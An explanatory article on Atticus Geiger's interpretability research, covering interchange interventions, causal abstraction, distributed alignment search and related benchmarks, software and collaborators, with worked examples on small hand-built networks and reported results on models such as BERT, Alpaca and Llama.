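# Atticus Geiger's influence on interpretability: interchange interventions, distributed alignment search and causal abstraction

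## Interchange interventions, activation patching and causal abstraction

Atticus Geiger researches interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. He received his doctorate in linguistics from Stanford University in 2023. He and Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and others at Stanford developed an experimental way to test explanations of a network, and he went on to lead a research group, Pr(Ai)²R.

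A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of numbers called activations, each layer computed from the one before by simple arithmetic. Anyone who has the network can list every step, but the list is millions of steps long and doesn't explain what the network is doing. People want a short description in familiar terms, for instance that some group of activations holds the carry in an addition. Such descriptions are easy to invent, and many different algorithms give the same outputs for the same inputs, so outputs alone can't show which one a network uses. In Geiger's test, researchers copy part of the network's internal state from its run on one input into its run on another, then check whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts.

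### The test on a small circuit

The algorithm has to be in a form that yields such predictions. One such form is a causal model, a set of variables, each with a fixed rule that computes its value from other variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a circuit with four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. Variable B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 match and 0 if they differ. B2 does the same for A3 and A4. The output C is 1 ("yes") if B1 and B2 are equal, which happens when both pairs match or both mismatch. Psychologists have long given versions of this puzzle to infants and animals because it requires comparing two relations.

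An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run. For example, one could set B2 to 1, regardless of A3 and A4, and read off C. In an interchange intervention, the chosen value comes from a second input. The circuit processes a base input, but B2 takes the value it would have on a source input. The same operation can be applied to a neural network, which is also a causal model, with activations as its variables. A practical advantage is that the copied activations are always ones the network produces on some input.

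The three authors built a tiny network by hand to go with the circuit. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units and one output. Write ReLU(n) for the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The first hidden layer is

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3).

So h1 and h2 are both 0 when the first pair matches, and one of them is 1 when it does not; h3 and h4 do this for the second pair. Let p = h1 + h2 and q = h3 + h4. The second hidden layer holds ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q, and the output is

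y = ReLU( ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − p) − 0.99p − 0.99q ).

An output of 0 counts as "yes" and anything above 0 as "no". The base input is (1, 1, 1, 0), which has one matching pair and one mismatched pair, and the source input is (1, 1, 0, 0), where both pairs match.

| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | no |
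| Source (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | yes |
| Base, with h3 and h4 copied from the source | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | yes |

The circuit predicts the same change. On the base input, B1 is 1 and B2 is 0, so C is 0. Setting B2 to its source value of 1 changes C to 1.

(The minus signs on the two 0.99 terms matter. Some text copies of the paper show the weights without them, and the example then breaks: the input (1, 0, 1, 0), with two mismatched pairs, would give 1.98 and a wrong "no". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, subtract the corresponding terms in a larger network on the same plan.)

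A different source, (1, 0, 0, 0), tests whether the swap merely carries over the source's answer. Its first pair differs and its second matches, so its answer is "no", the same as the base's. Copying h3 and h4 from this source into the base run gives an output of 0, which means "yes". The circuit predicts this result, whereas a copied answer would have been "no".

### The general condition

Causal abstraction is the relation that these swaps test for. Call the network L and the algorithm H. One map, τ, translates a complete set of values in L into values of H's variables. In the example it reads B2 as 1 when h3 and h4 are equal, and C as 1 when y is 0. It ignores the second hidden layer, which has no counterpart in the circuit. Another map, ω, translates interventions on L into interventions on H. Write Run(L, i) for all the values in L once intervention i is in place and the computation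 has finished. The condition is that, for every permitted intervention i,

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)).

Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must always give what the algorithm gives under the matching intervention. If each variable of H also has its own separate group of activations in L, as B1 and B2 do here, H is called a constructive abstraction of L.

Trained networks almost never satisfy the exact condition for causal abstraction on all inputs, so researchers measure how closely a network matches the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network produces the output the algorithm predicts. IIA compares only outputs, whereas the full condition also covers intermediate variables.

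The hand-built network has 16 possible inputs, which give 256 pairs of base and source. Copying h3 and h4 together gives the predicted answer on all 256, an IIA of 100%. The hypothesis that h3 alone holds B2 is false, because h3 responds to only one of the two ways the second pair can differ. With base (1, 1, 0, 1) and source (1, 1, 0, 0), for example, copying h3 leaves h4 at 1 and the output at 0.01, but the circuit predicts "yes". The hypothesis is still right on 176 of the 256 pairs, about 69%. Copying nothing would be right on the half of the pairs where B2 has the same value in base and source. An IIA of 69% can therefore accompany a wrong hypothesis about where a variable is stored, and the figure means little without the score for copying nothing.

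### What patching measures

Many interpretability researchers call interchange interventions "activation patching". In his 2023 talk *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, Geiger treated the two names as equivalent and distinguished the operation from methods that push activations to values no real input produces. Some researchers use "patching" more loosely, to include overwriting activations with zeros or averages.

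Activation patching and interchange interventions differ mainly in the question researchers use them to answer. Someone who patches usually wants to know how much a component contributes to an output. In the network above, moving from the base (1, 1, 1, 0) to the source (1, 1, 0, 0) changes the output by −0.01. Patching h3 and h4 alone also changes it by −0.01, and patching h1 and h2 alone has no effect, so the whole effect runs through h3 and h4. This is useful, but it doesn't show what the two units represent. They might represent the relation between x3 and x4, the raw value of x3, or the final answer. To tell these apart, a researcher needs a hypothesis that predicts the output for each swap, including swaps that should produce an output different from the normal answer to either input.

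In his lecture *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Geiger considers a language model that adds two-digit numbers. The base input is 17 + 25, where the units produce a carry, and the source input is 30 + 47, where they do not. If some part of the model holds the carry, and only the carry, then copying that part's activations from the source run into the base run should change the output from 42 to 32. A patching study that measured how far the output had moved towards 77, the source's answer, could easily miss this effect.

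### Two lines of descent

The phrase "interchange intervention" comes from Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*. The paper studies whether a language model has learned that "not" reverses an inference. For example, "dancing" implies "moving", but "not moving" implies "not dancing". They wrote 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The three children are not holding plants" and the same sentence with "flowers". The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. A short algorithm solves it by storing the relation between the two words in one variable, reversing it if the sentence contains "not", and returning the result.

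They studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. After ordinary training on inference, it got 94.4% of the pairs without "not" right but only 2.2% of the pairs with it, so it was ignoring the negation almost completely. Extra training on negated pairs raised the second figure to 90.0%, on words that BERT had not seen under negation. To test whether BERT had learned the algorithm or some other trick, the team considered 36 places where it might store the word relation, tried a random sample of swaps at each, and chose the most promising one, in the third of BERT's twelve layers. There they ran about seven million swaps, one for every ordered pair of examples. They then looked for sets of examples within which every swap had the result the algorithm predicts. The largest set had 98 examples, and three others had 63, 47 and 37.

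Ninety-eight examples are under 4% of the data, which is weak support for the claim that BERT contains the algorithm, so the "partially" in the title is warranted. Still, the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the swaps had random effects, the expected number of such sets with more than 20 members would be below one in a hundred million. Ninety-eight is also a lower bound, because the team searched only one location exhaustively and used a quick, greedy method to find the sets. The paper lacked a theory of why passing the test should count as implementing an algorithm, and Geiger and colleagues wrote that the method was "not yet formally grounded".

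*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) grounded interchange interventions in existing mathematical work, by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern among others, on when a coarse causal model is faithful to a finer one. The paper's example is a network that adds three numbers. If the network first adds x and y, stores the sum in some location, and then adds z, copying the value at that location from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) must give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If this holds for all pairs of inputs, and a parallel test succeeds for the location that stores z, the two-step algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

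The experiment used a harder inference task, with sentences like "every silly professor sells not every book", for which the correct answer follows from a tree of intermediate steps. After training on the task, BERT reached 88.5% accuracy and an LSTM, an older type of network, reached 46.3%. For each step in the tree, Geiger and his colleagues took 1,000 examples and ran interchange interventions on all one million ordered pairs. This time they required a successful set to include at least one swap that should change the answer, so that a set couldn't succeed just because all its swaps should leave the answer unchanged. For nearly every step, they found sizeable sets of examples on which BERT behaved as the tree predicts. The sets for the LSTM were much smaller. They tested each step separately, so the results support claims about individual steps but don't establish that BERT computes the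 whole tree.

The same paper argues against probes, the standard tool at the time, because they can detect information that a network doesn't use. A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from a network's activations. Geiger and colleagues probed BERT for the logical relation between the objects of the two sentences and found it almost everywhere they looked. When they swapped activations, they found only a few places where that information affected the answer, the best of which was in the fourth layer.

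The other line starts from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians and computer scientists such as James Robins, Sander Greenland and Judea Pearl developed long before it was applied to language models. Suppose changing X affects Y partly through an intermediate variable Z. The indirect effect is the change in Y when X stays the same but Z is set to the value it would have had under the new X. Setting Z this way is an interchange intervention. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used this method to find which neurons and attention heads (the components that move information between words) carry gender bias in language models. The effects were concentrated in a small part of the network.

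Vig's paper and Geiger's both date from April 2020. Geiger and colleagues discuss Vig's results, but the two teams had different aims. Vig's team was measuring how much of an effect passes through each component and had no algorithm to test. In later work, Geiger, Harding and Icard credit both papers with the operation.

Much of the best-known patching research descends from mediation. In causal tracing, Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) added random noise to a model's input and looked for the internal states that carry a fact through to the answer. Kevin Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification, looking for the components that lead a model to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They used path patching, a refinement that copies activations along one connection at a time, to trace a circuit, which is a subnetwork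 responsible for one behaviour. In his lecture, Geiger classes causal tracing and the circuit papers as mediation and lists work that uses abstraction separately. Not every use of activation patching, then, reflects his influence. His group contributed the practice of pairing each swap in the network with a swap in an explicit algorithm.

### One theory for many methods

In an article submitted to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in January 2023 and published in May 2025, Geiger and colleagues argue that causal abstraction is the common theory behind most of these techniques. For each method, they ask which high-level causal model it implicitly tests.

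Mediation analysis corresponds to a chain of three variables, from input to mediator to output. If there is no direct arrow from input to output, the input's entire effect on the output passes through the mediator. Path patching is an interchange intervention whose copied values come from earlier interchange interventions. Ablation, in which researchers disable a component to see what stops working, corresponds to a model with an input, an output and a binary variable for whether the component is disabled. That variable doesn't represent the value the component held, so ablation can show that a network uses a concept but not how.

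Other methods required an extension of the theory. Networks often spread a concept over many neurons, each of which also helps represent other concepts. To change one concept without changing the others, a researcher must adjust each neuron by an amount that depends on its current value. The usual definition of an intervention doesn't allow this, because it sets a variable to a constant. The extended theory therefore allows operations that transform the rule determining a variable's value instead of overwriting it, provided they combine as neatly as ordinary interventions do. In practice, researchers use an invertible function, called an alignment map, to express the activations in new coordinates, make the swap there and convert back. Distributed alignment search, Geiger's best-known method, learns such a map from data.

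Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that encode a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, few of them active at once, and then reconstruct the activations from them. If the reconstruction were perfect, the encoding would be an alignment map. Reconstruction is never perfect, so Geiger and colleagues class the encoding as an approximate alignment map. The features also have no labels, so researchers still have to match them to the variables of an algorithm and test the match by intervening.

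Activation steering is harder to fit into the theory. A researcher adds a fixed vector to the activations to push a model's text towards some topic or tone, and the result may be a state that no input would ever produce. The theory can accommodate this if ω translates steering interventions instead of swaps. But Geiger and his coauthors accept that such an analysis may show how to control a model's reasoning without showing how the model reasons. A vector could even have the same value on every input, so that swapping it would have no effect, and still work for steering.

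In his 2023 talk Geiger went further and said that pretty much everything in mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer networks, fits within causal abstraction. He is probably right, though partly because the framework is so broad. Almost any experiment on a network counts as a test of some causal model if the model can have three variables and one of them can be an on-off switch. The framework is more useful for comparing methods, because describing two methods in the same terms shows how much stricter a test of a hypothesis one is than the other.

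### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing is the closest rival. Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published it in 2022. It also starts from a hypothesis in the form of a causal model matched to parts of a network and copies activations between inputs, but it differs in which copies it allows. For each part that matters under the hypothesis, it draws a random source input on which the matching variable has the same value as on the base input. For parts the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, it can use any source input. If the hypothesis is right, these replacements should leave the network's performance intact.

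In the hand-built network, causal scrubbing could replace h3 and h4 for the base input (1, 1, 1, 0) with their values from an input ending in (0, 1). The output should stay at 0.01 because (0, 1) is mismatched, just like (1, 0). Causal scrubbing would never use a source input ending in (0, 0), because that swap changes B2 and the method doesn't intervene on the algorithm to predict the result.

This leaves room for disagreement. Under a deliberately bad hypothesis about the same network, h1 and h2 together hold a complete copy of the input, and so do h3 and h4. The final step (everything after the first hidden layer) judges the first pair from the copy in h3 and h4 and the second pair from the copy in h1 and h2. This gives correct answers on ordinary inputs, but every detail is false, since neither group holds the whole input and the hypothesis reverses their roles. Scrubbing still accepts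 the hypothesis, because a source must agree with the base on the variable's value. That value is the entire input, so the only permitted source is the base itself. The swaps therefore never change any activations, and performance is perfect.

The first swap in the table refutes the bad hypothesis. The swap copies h3 and h4 from the run on (1, 1, 0, 0) into the run on (1, 1, 1, 0). If the hypothesis were true, the final step would receive a matching first pair from the copied values and a mismatched second pair from the rest of the base run, so the answer should be "no". The network outputs 0, which means "yes".

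Nobody would seriously propose that hypothesis, but milder versions of the problem are easy to imagine, because scrubbing can make fewer swaps when a hypothesis assigns more information to each variable. In another respect, scrubbing is a stricter test than an ordinary interchange intervention. It replaces activations along every connection, working back recursively to the inputs, so one run can combine activations from far more inputs. It can therefore catch errors that appear only in unusual combinations, but the computation required may grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

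## Distributed alignment search: finding a variable spread over many neurons

The swaps described so far copy whole neurons. This works in the hand-built network because h3 and h4 hold only B2, but nothing in ordinary training makes a network store each variable in separate neurons.

In a layer with two neurons, (a, b), later layers might use a + b as one variable and a − b as another. The base input produces (2, 1), with a sum of 3 and a difference of 1, and the source input produces (−3, 1), with a sum of −2 and a difference of −4. To test the first variable alone, a researcher needs a state with the source's sum, −2, and the base's difference, 1. Copying a from the source, with or without b, reproduces the source state (−3, 1), which changes both the sum and the difference. Copying only b changes nothing, because b is 1 in both runs.

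We can solve this by describing the layer by its sum and difference, copying the sum from one run into the other, and converting back. This gives a = (−2 + 1)/2 = −0.5 and b = (−2 − 1)/2 = −1.5. The test needs this state, but neither number occurs in either run, so the intervention gives the neurons values that the network didn't produce by itself.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such coordinates from data. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with a similar example, a two-neuron network whose weights rotate the inputs by 20°. The network computes "and" correctly for all four possible inputs. But copying the first neuron's value from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) gives an output of −0.26, which means "false", where the algorithm predicts "true". Rotating the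 activations back by 20° makes every swap give the predicted answer, so testing only individual neurons would have led someone to reject a correct hypothesis.

### How the search works

DAS uses an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the activation space without stretching it. In the sum-and-difference example, the rows of R are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The procedure has five steps.

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm with a variable X, a layer to search, and the number k of coordinates that X may occupy.
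2. For many pairs of base b and source s, the algorithm runs on b with X set to its value on s. Its output, y*, is the target for that pair.
3. The researcher freezes the network's weights and starts from a random R.
4. For each pair, the program rotates both sets of activations, copies the first k coordinates from source to base, rotates back and lets the network finish. Gradient descent then adjusts R to make y* more probable.
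5. The researcher measures IIA on fresh pairs.

If h_b and h_s are the layer's activations on the two inputs, the swap in step 4 produces

h* = Rᵀ( (I − P) R h_b + P R h_s ),

where P keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to 0, I is the identity matrix, and Rᵀ undoes the rotation. The loss is

Loss(R) = − Σ log p(y* | b, with h* in place of h_b),

summed over all pairs. With several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates and can have its own source.

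If W is the first k rows of R, the formula for the swap simplifies to h* = h_b + WᵀW(h_s − h_b), which adds to h_b only the part of h_s − h_b that lies in the chosen subspace. In the example, h_s − h_b is (−5, 0), its part along the direction (1, 1) is (−2.5, −2.5), and adding that to (2, 1) gives (−0.5, −1.5) again. The other rows of R don't affect the result. As Geiger and colleagues point out, finding a two-dimensional subspace of a 512-dimensional layer therefore requires learning only about 1,000 numbers, instead of the 262,144 in the full matrix.

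Unlike a probe, DAS is trained on the network's output after a swap, so swapping a subspace that contains X but has no influence on the output does not reduce the training loss.

### The first experiments

The first task was the matching puzzle again, with random vectors in place of 0s and 1s. Geiger's team trained a three-layer network on 1.92 million examples until it was always right, including on vectors it had not seen. They then tested three algorithms that solve the puzzle. One computes whether each pair matches, another computes this for the left pair only, and the last stores the first object and does all the comparisons in the final step.

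In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100% for the algorithm with both relations when each relation had eight dimensions, and 88% when each had one. For the algorithm that stores the first object, IIA stayed near 50%, which is chance. By the third layer, IIA was near 50% for the algorithm with both relations as well, presumably because the network had already combined them. These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs, but overfitting is unlikely to explain them because there were 640,000 pairs and R had at most 32 × 32 entries.

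The comparison with neuron swaps is less reliable, because the "brute-force" search that reached 60% tried only blocks of adjacent neurons. The neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation scored 73%, so the search had missed better ones. The team estimated that trying every set of 16 neurons out of 32 would take about 19 years (6 × 10⁸ seconds), compared with eight minutes for DAS.

They also returned to the negation task from 2020, with a BERT model trained to solve it perfectly. DAS found an IIA of 100% in the ninth layer, with 256 dimensions for whether the sentence contains "not" and another 256 for the relation between the two words. (The paper prints the same nine brute-force scores for this task as for the puzzle, which is probably a copying error.)

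A second rotation, inside the subspace for the word relation, split that subspace into parts that held the identities of the individual words, with an IIA of up to 98%. The subspace therefore stored the two words side by side rather than the relation itself. In the matching network the same test stayed at chance, so the layer there did hold "same or different" without holding the objects. A variable can thus have a perfect IIA even when a finer description of the network doesn't include it.

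Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. It failed on small networks, but IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A wide enough layer contains some directions that, by chance, change the output as required, and gradient descent is good at finding them.

### Boundless DAS on Alpaca

The researcher still had to choose k. For a layer with 1,024 dimensions, that could mean 1,024 separate searches. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, let gradient descent choose it too. In their version, Boundless DAS, each rotated coordinate i is a blend of source and base, and the source's share is

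m_i = σ((i − start)/β) · σ((end − i)/β),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The search learns "start" and "end" along with R. As training lowers β, the shares approach 0 or 1, and the blend becomes an ordinary swap. The algorithm, the layer and the word position remain the researcher's choice.

They applied this to Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. They told it to say yes if an item cost between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and no otherwise. Alpaca got 85% of these right. The team compared four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly.

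| Algorithm | Variable swapped | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Left and right boundary | That check, and whether the price is below the upper limit | 86% | about 50% |
| Mid-point distance | The mid-point of the two limits | 70% | about 60% |
| Bracket identity | The two limits, as one variable | 72% | about 60% |

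The two boundary-checking algorithms beat the random rotation by 36 to 40 points, and the other algorithms beat it by 10 to 12. One boundary algorithm is a coarser version of the other, so the two are compatible. In successful runs, each variable took up only 5 to 10% of the layer's dimensions.

The rotations kept working in new settings, which is more convincing than the scores themselves. A rotation trained with the limits 5.49 and 8.49 scored 94% on those limits and 95% on the limits 2.51 and 5.51. IIA was still 83% when irrelevant text came before the instruction, or when the answers were "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". The team also ran the search on a randomly initialised model of the same size. Its IIA reached 69% at best, barely above the 66% for always giving the most common answer, and fell to 0% in every transfer test.

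Wu and colleagues note that a failed search proves little. The variable may be present in a form that no rotation can isolate, or nobody may have thought to test the right algorithm.

### Training the network to fit the algorithm

DAS took its loss from interchange intervention training, an older method that keeps the alignment fixed and changes the network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method. The researcher first decides which neurons should hold each variable. Training then performs swaps and adjusts the network's weights whenever the output differs from the algorithm's. The correction reaches the layers below the swap through both the base run and the source run. If the loss falls to zero, the algorithm with that variable is a causal abstraction of the network.

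The best-known test used images of four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit determined which of the other three the network had to report. The test images had certain digits in positions where they never appeared in training. A standard image network got 99.1% right in training and 0% in the test. Interchange intervention training raised the test score to 93.9%, and adding a loss for reading the digits directly raised it to 96.0%.

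This gain depended on swaps between different corners of the grid, which encode the extra knowledge that all four variables are digits. With swaps only between matching corners, test accuracy was 0.09%, so the causal structure alone was not enough. Cross-corner swaps let the network train on combinations missing from the training images. Plain data augmentation, which pastes corners of one image into another, did almost as well, with 90.9% accuracy.

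The evidence for the method is stronger on the quantifier sentences from the 2021 study. With data augmentation, BERT's answers were nearly perfect but its IIA was very low, so it was answering correctly without using the intended computation. Interchange intervention training brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100% when the variable was in the sixth layer or later. The method did poorly on a grid-world navigation task when tested with a new direction of movement, getting 0.26% of action sequences right, or 14.7% with the additional loss.

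Later uses of the method have been specialised. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), for example, uses it to predict blood glucose in type 1 diabetes. Geiger and colleagues wrote in their 2025 journal article that no state-of-the-art model yet had an architecture or loss designed around interpretability.

### DAS against other methods

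Until 2025, researchers mostly tested new methods on tasks of their own choosing. *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) set common tasks, models and metrics. One half of the benchmark compares ways of finding circuits. The other half measures how well a method locates a given variable of a given algorithm, using IIA on most tasks.

DAS was compared with methods that learn a mask selecting which of a fixed set of features to swap. The features were single neurons, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), or features from public sparse autoencoders. The simplest baseline swapped the layer's entire activation vector. The results below are for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The variables are the position of the correct answer in multiple-choice science questions, the continent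 of a city, and the carry in two-digit addition.

| Method | Answer position | Continent | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 74% (84%) | 75% (83%) | 54% (65%) |
| Mask on neurons | 69% (82%) | 68% (80%) | 47% (58%) |
| Mask on principal components | 72% (83%) | 62% (74%) | 37% (56%) |
| Mask on sparse autoencoder features | 55% (67%) | 64% (72%) | 38% (55%) |
| Entire vector | 47% (72%) | 53% (62%) | 35% (45%) |

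DAS had an advantage because it can build new directions to suit the algorithm, while the masks can only choose among existing ones. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat its score as a target for methods that find features without such guidance. The comparison between neurons and autoencoder features is fairer, since both used the same kind of mask. The autoencoder features did no better than neurons and often did worse, which was disappointing because autoencoders are meant to find better units than neurons.

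Every method did poorly at finding the carry variable. The benchmark uses Geiger's addition example to illustrate a successful intervention, but there is little evidence that models add this way. Llama showed only faint signs of a carry variable. In Gemma-2 2B all methods were at chance, and DAS, at 35% in its best layer, was below the masks at 43 to 44%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that rotations can't separate, but the benchmark can't show which.

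### Sorting the inputs

An IIA of 65% might mean that the algorithm is slightly wrong for all inputs, or that it is right for some and useless for the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish these cases in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They keep only inputs that the model answers correctly, find an alignment with DAS or another method, and link two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted outputs. Then they look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. This returns to the approach of the 2020 negation study and adds a classifier that learns to predict which group a new input belongs to, which guards against selecting favorable examples after the fact.

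In their simplest case, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, to evaluate "(o1 and o2) or o3", where o1, o2 and o3 are true-or-false conditions. DAS found a place that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%. The inputs fell into two groups, according to whether "o1 and o2" was true, which suggests that the place held only o3. If so, swaps within either group succeed, because the answer is o3 when "o1 and o2" is false and "true" whatever o3 is when "o1 and o2" is true. Swaps between groups can fail. If the conditions are independent and each is true half the time, a place that held o3 perfectly would score 81%, close to the measured 78%. Adding "o1 and o2" to the algorithm as a separate variable and repeating the procedure recovered the rest of the formula.

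They also tested Gemma-2 2B on lists of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs had a link, but the hypothesis worked for the first three positions and the last, and failed mainly in between. Selecting inputs by position gave an IIA of 90%, and a classifier that used the model's internal features raised it to 98%. Earlier researchers had found the same weakness in the middle of the list by inspecting each position, and the method recovered this result without needing the positions to be specified in advance.

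A third experiment used a variant of DAS to try to isolate a city's language in Llama-3.1 8B without disturbing its country or continent, but the IIA on held-out data was only 14.3%. Sorting produced groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with an IIA of about 98%. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a subspace with no influence on the answer would also score highly. The high score is therefore weak evidence that the subspace holds the language, and the failure of swaps between languages suggests that it mostly doesn't.

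## The people, software and laboratories that carried the methods

Most of the methods described so far came from a small group at Stanford, which Geiger joined as an undergraduate. For his honours thesis, he built an artificial dataset to test whether neural networks could learn the logic of words like "every" and "not". The 2021 abstraction study tested BERT on sentences of the same kind. According to Geiger's CV, Christopher Potts and Thomas Icard advised him on the thesis and later on his doctorate.

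Potts is a linguist, and the early test cases (negation, quantifiers) are problems from linguistics. He co-authored ten of Geiger's twenty papers in ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning publications. Icard, a philosopher who works on logic and causation, helped develop the theory of when a network counts as implementing an algorithm. Noah Goodman, a cognitive scientist, joined them to work on interchange intervention training and DAS.

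Zhengxuan Wu, then a doctoral student, did the most to extend the methods beyond small networks. He led the work on Boundless DAS and much of the software described below. Jing Huang worked on stricter tests. In 2023 Huang, Geiger and others checked descriptions that GPT-4 had written of individual neurons in GPT-2 XL. They found that even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts described. Aryaman Arora renewed the use of the methods to study grammar.

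### Software and tests

An interchange intervention runs a model on two inputs and copies activations from one run into the other at a specific layer and word position. DAS also needs gradients to flow through the copy. Writing this code afresh for every model is slow and easy to get wrong. In 2024 Wu, Geiger, Arora, Huang and others released pyvene, a free Python library that performs interventions from a short configuration giving the layer, component, word position and kind of intervention. Interventions can be fixed, as in ordinary patching, or have trainable parts, such as a DAS rotation, which users can save and share. Neel Nanda's TransformerLens already let researchers patch activations, but pyvene made it easier to train interventions.

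RAVEL, a test that Huang, Wu and colleagues published in 2024, measures whether a method can change one fact about a thing without changing the others. If a researcher copies the "country" subspace from a run on Tokyo into a run on Paris, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. A version of DAS trained on both goals did best on Llama 2 7B. The continent task in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues comes from RAVEL.

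CausalGym (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) does something similar for grammar, using pairs of sentences that require different continuations, such as a singular or a plural verb. DAS again outperformed the other methods, on models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers then followed one model through training and found that it acquired the mechanisms for two difficult constructions in distinct stages, not gradually.

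Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) uses the same operation to adapt a model instead of explaining it. As before, W holds the directions of a small subspace and h is the activations at one layer. Where DAS copies the new coordinates from a source input, the main version of ReFT learns them:

h* = h + Wᵀ(Ah + b − Wh).

ReFT trains W, A and b to improve performance on a task and leaves the model's own weights frozen. For a layer 4,096 numbers wide and a four-dimensional subspace, this means training about 33,000 numbers per intervention. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024) reported that ReFT needs 15 to 65 times fewer trained parameters than LoRA, the usual way of adapting a model with little compute, which learns small changes to the weights. ReFT did well on commonsense questions and instruction following but trailed LoRA on arithmetic. Because ReFT doesn't test whether a model follows a particular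 algorithm, its success shows that changing a small subspace is enough to change what the model does, but not that the model stored any particular variable there.

The same people also published results unfavorable to intervention methods. AxBench, which Wu led with Arora and Geiger in 2025, compares ways of making a model bring up a given concept. Other language models grade each text from 0 to 2 for coherence, for following the prompt and for the presence of the concept. Geiger explains in his lecture that the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. Asking the model to mention the concept scored higher than every method tested that intervenes on activations.

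### The Pr(Ai)²R Group

In October 2023 Geiger started a remote non-profit called the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group, or Pr(Ai)²R. It offered research internships to students in different countries. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to the group of $737,000 over two years for research, open-source course materials and a mentorship programme (*Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group*).

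Amir Zur, Maheep Chaudhary and Sonakshi Chauhan listed the group as their affiliation on the long journal article about causal abstraction. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested public sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small on RAVEL. The autoencoder features struggled to match plain neurons and fell far short of DAS, and the larger benchmark produced similar results months later. Chauhan and Geiger found that a GPT-2 model trained on logical reasoning gathers information at punctuation marks.

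Two papers from this period addressed decisions that DAS leaves to the researcher. HyperDAS (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network that takes a description of a concept and picks both the word positions and the subspace. Theodora-Mara Pîslar, Sara Magliacane and Geiger (2025) allowed a network to follow different algorithms on different inputs and looked for the combination that covers the most inputs without losing accuracy. Li and colleagues, who sorted inputs as described above, also suspected that one algorithm rarely fits every input.

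Geiger now works at Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools. Goodfire's *Stanford Guest Lectures* records a guest lecture he gave for the company in autumn 2025, and Stanford listed him under Goodfire when he taught a spring 2026 interpretability course with Icard, Zur and Huang. His roles overlapped, since his homepage still called him the principal investigator of Pr(Ai)²R in January 2026. He has been a lead or senior author on several projects at Goodfire.

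### Tracking beliefs and retrieving names

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2026), Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, including Geiger, studied how Llama-3-70B-Instruct keeps track of characters' beliefs. For example, if Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, the model has to track who filled what to answer what Bob believes is in the bottle.

They found that the model labels characters, objects and drinks by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer are each labeled "first", and Carla, the cup and coffee are each labeled "second". At the word "beer", the model stores the labels of Bob and the bottle alongside beer's own. When asked about Bob and the bottle, it uses their labels to look back for the matching drink and retrieves that drink's label, "first". A second lookback uses this label to retrieve the word "beer".

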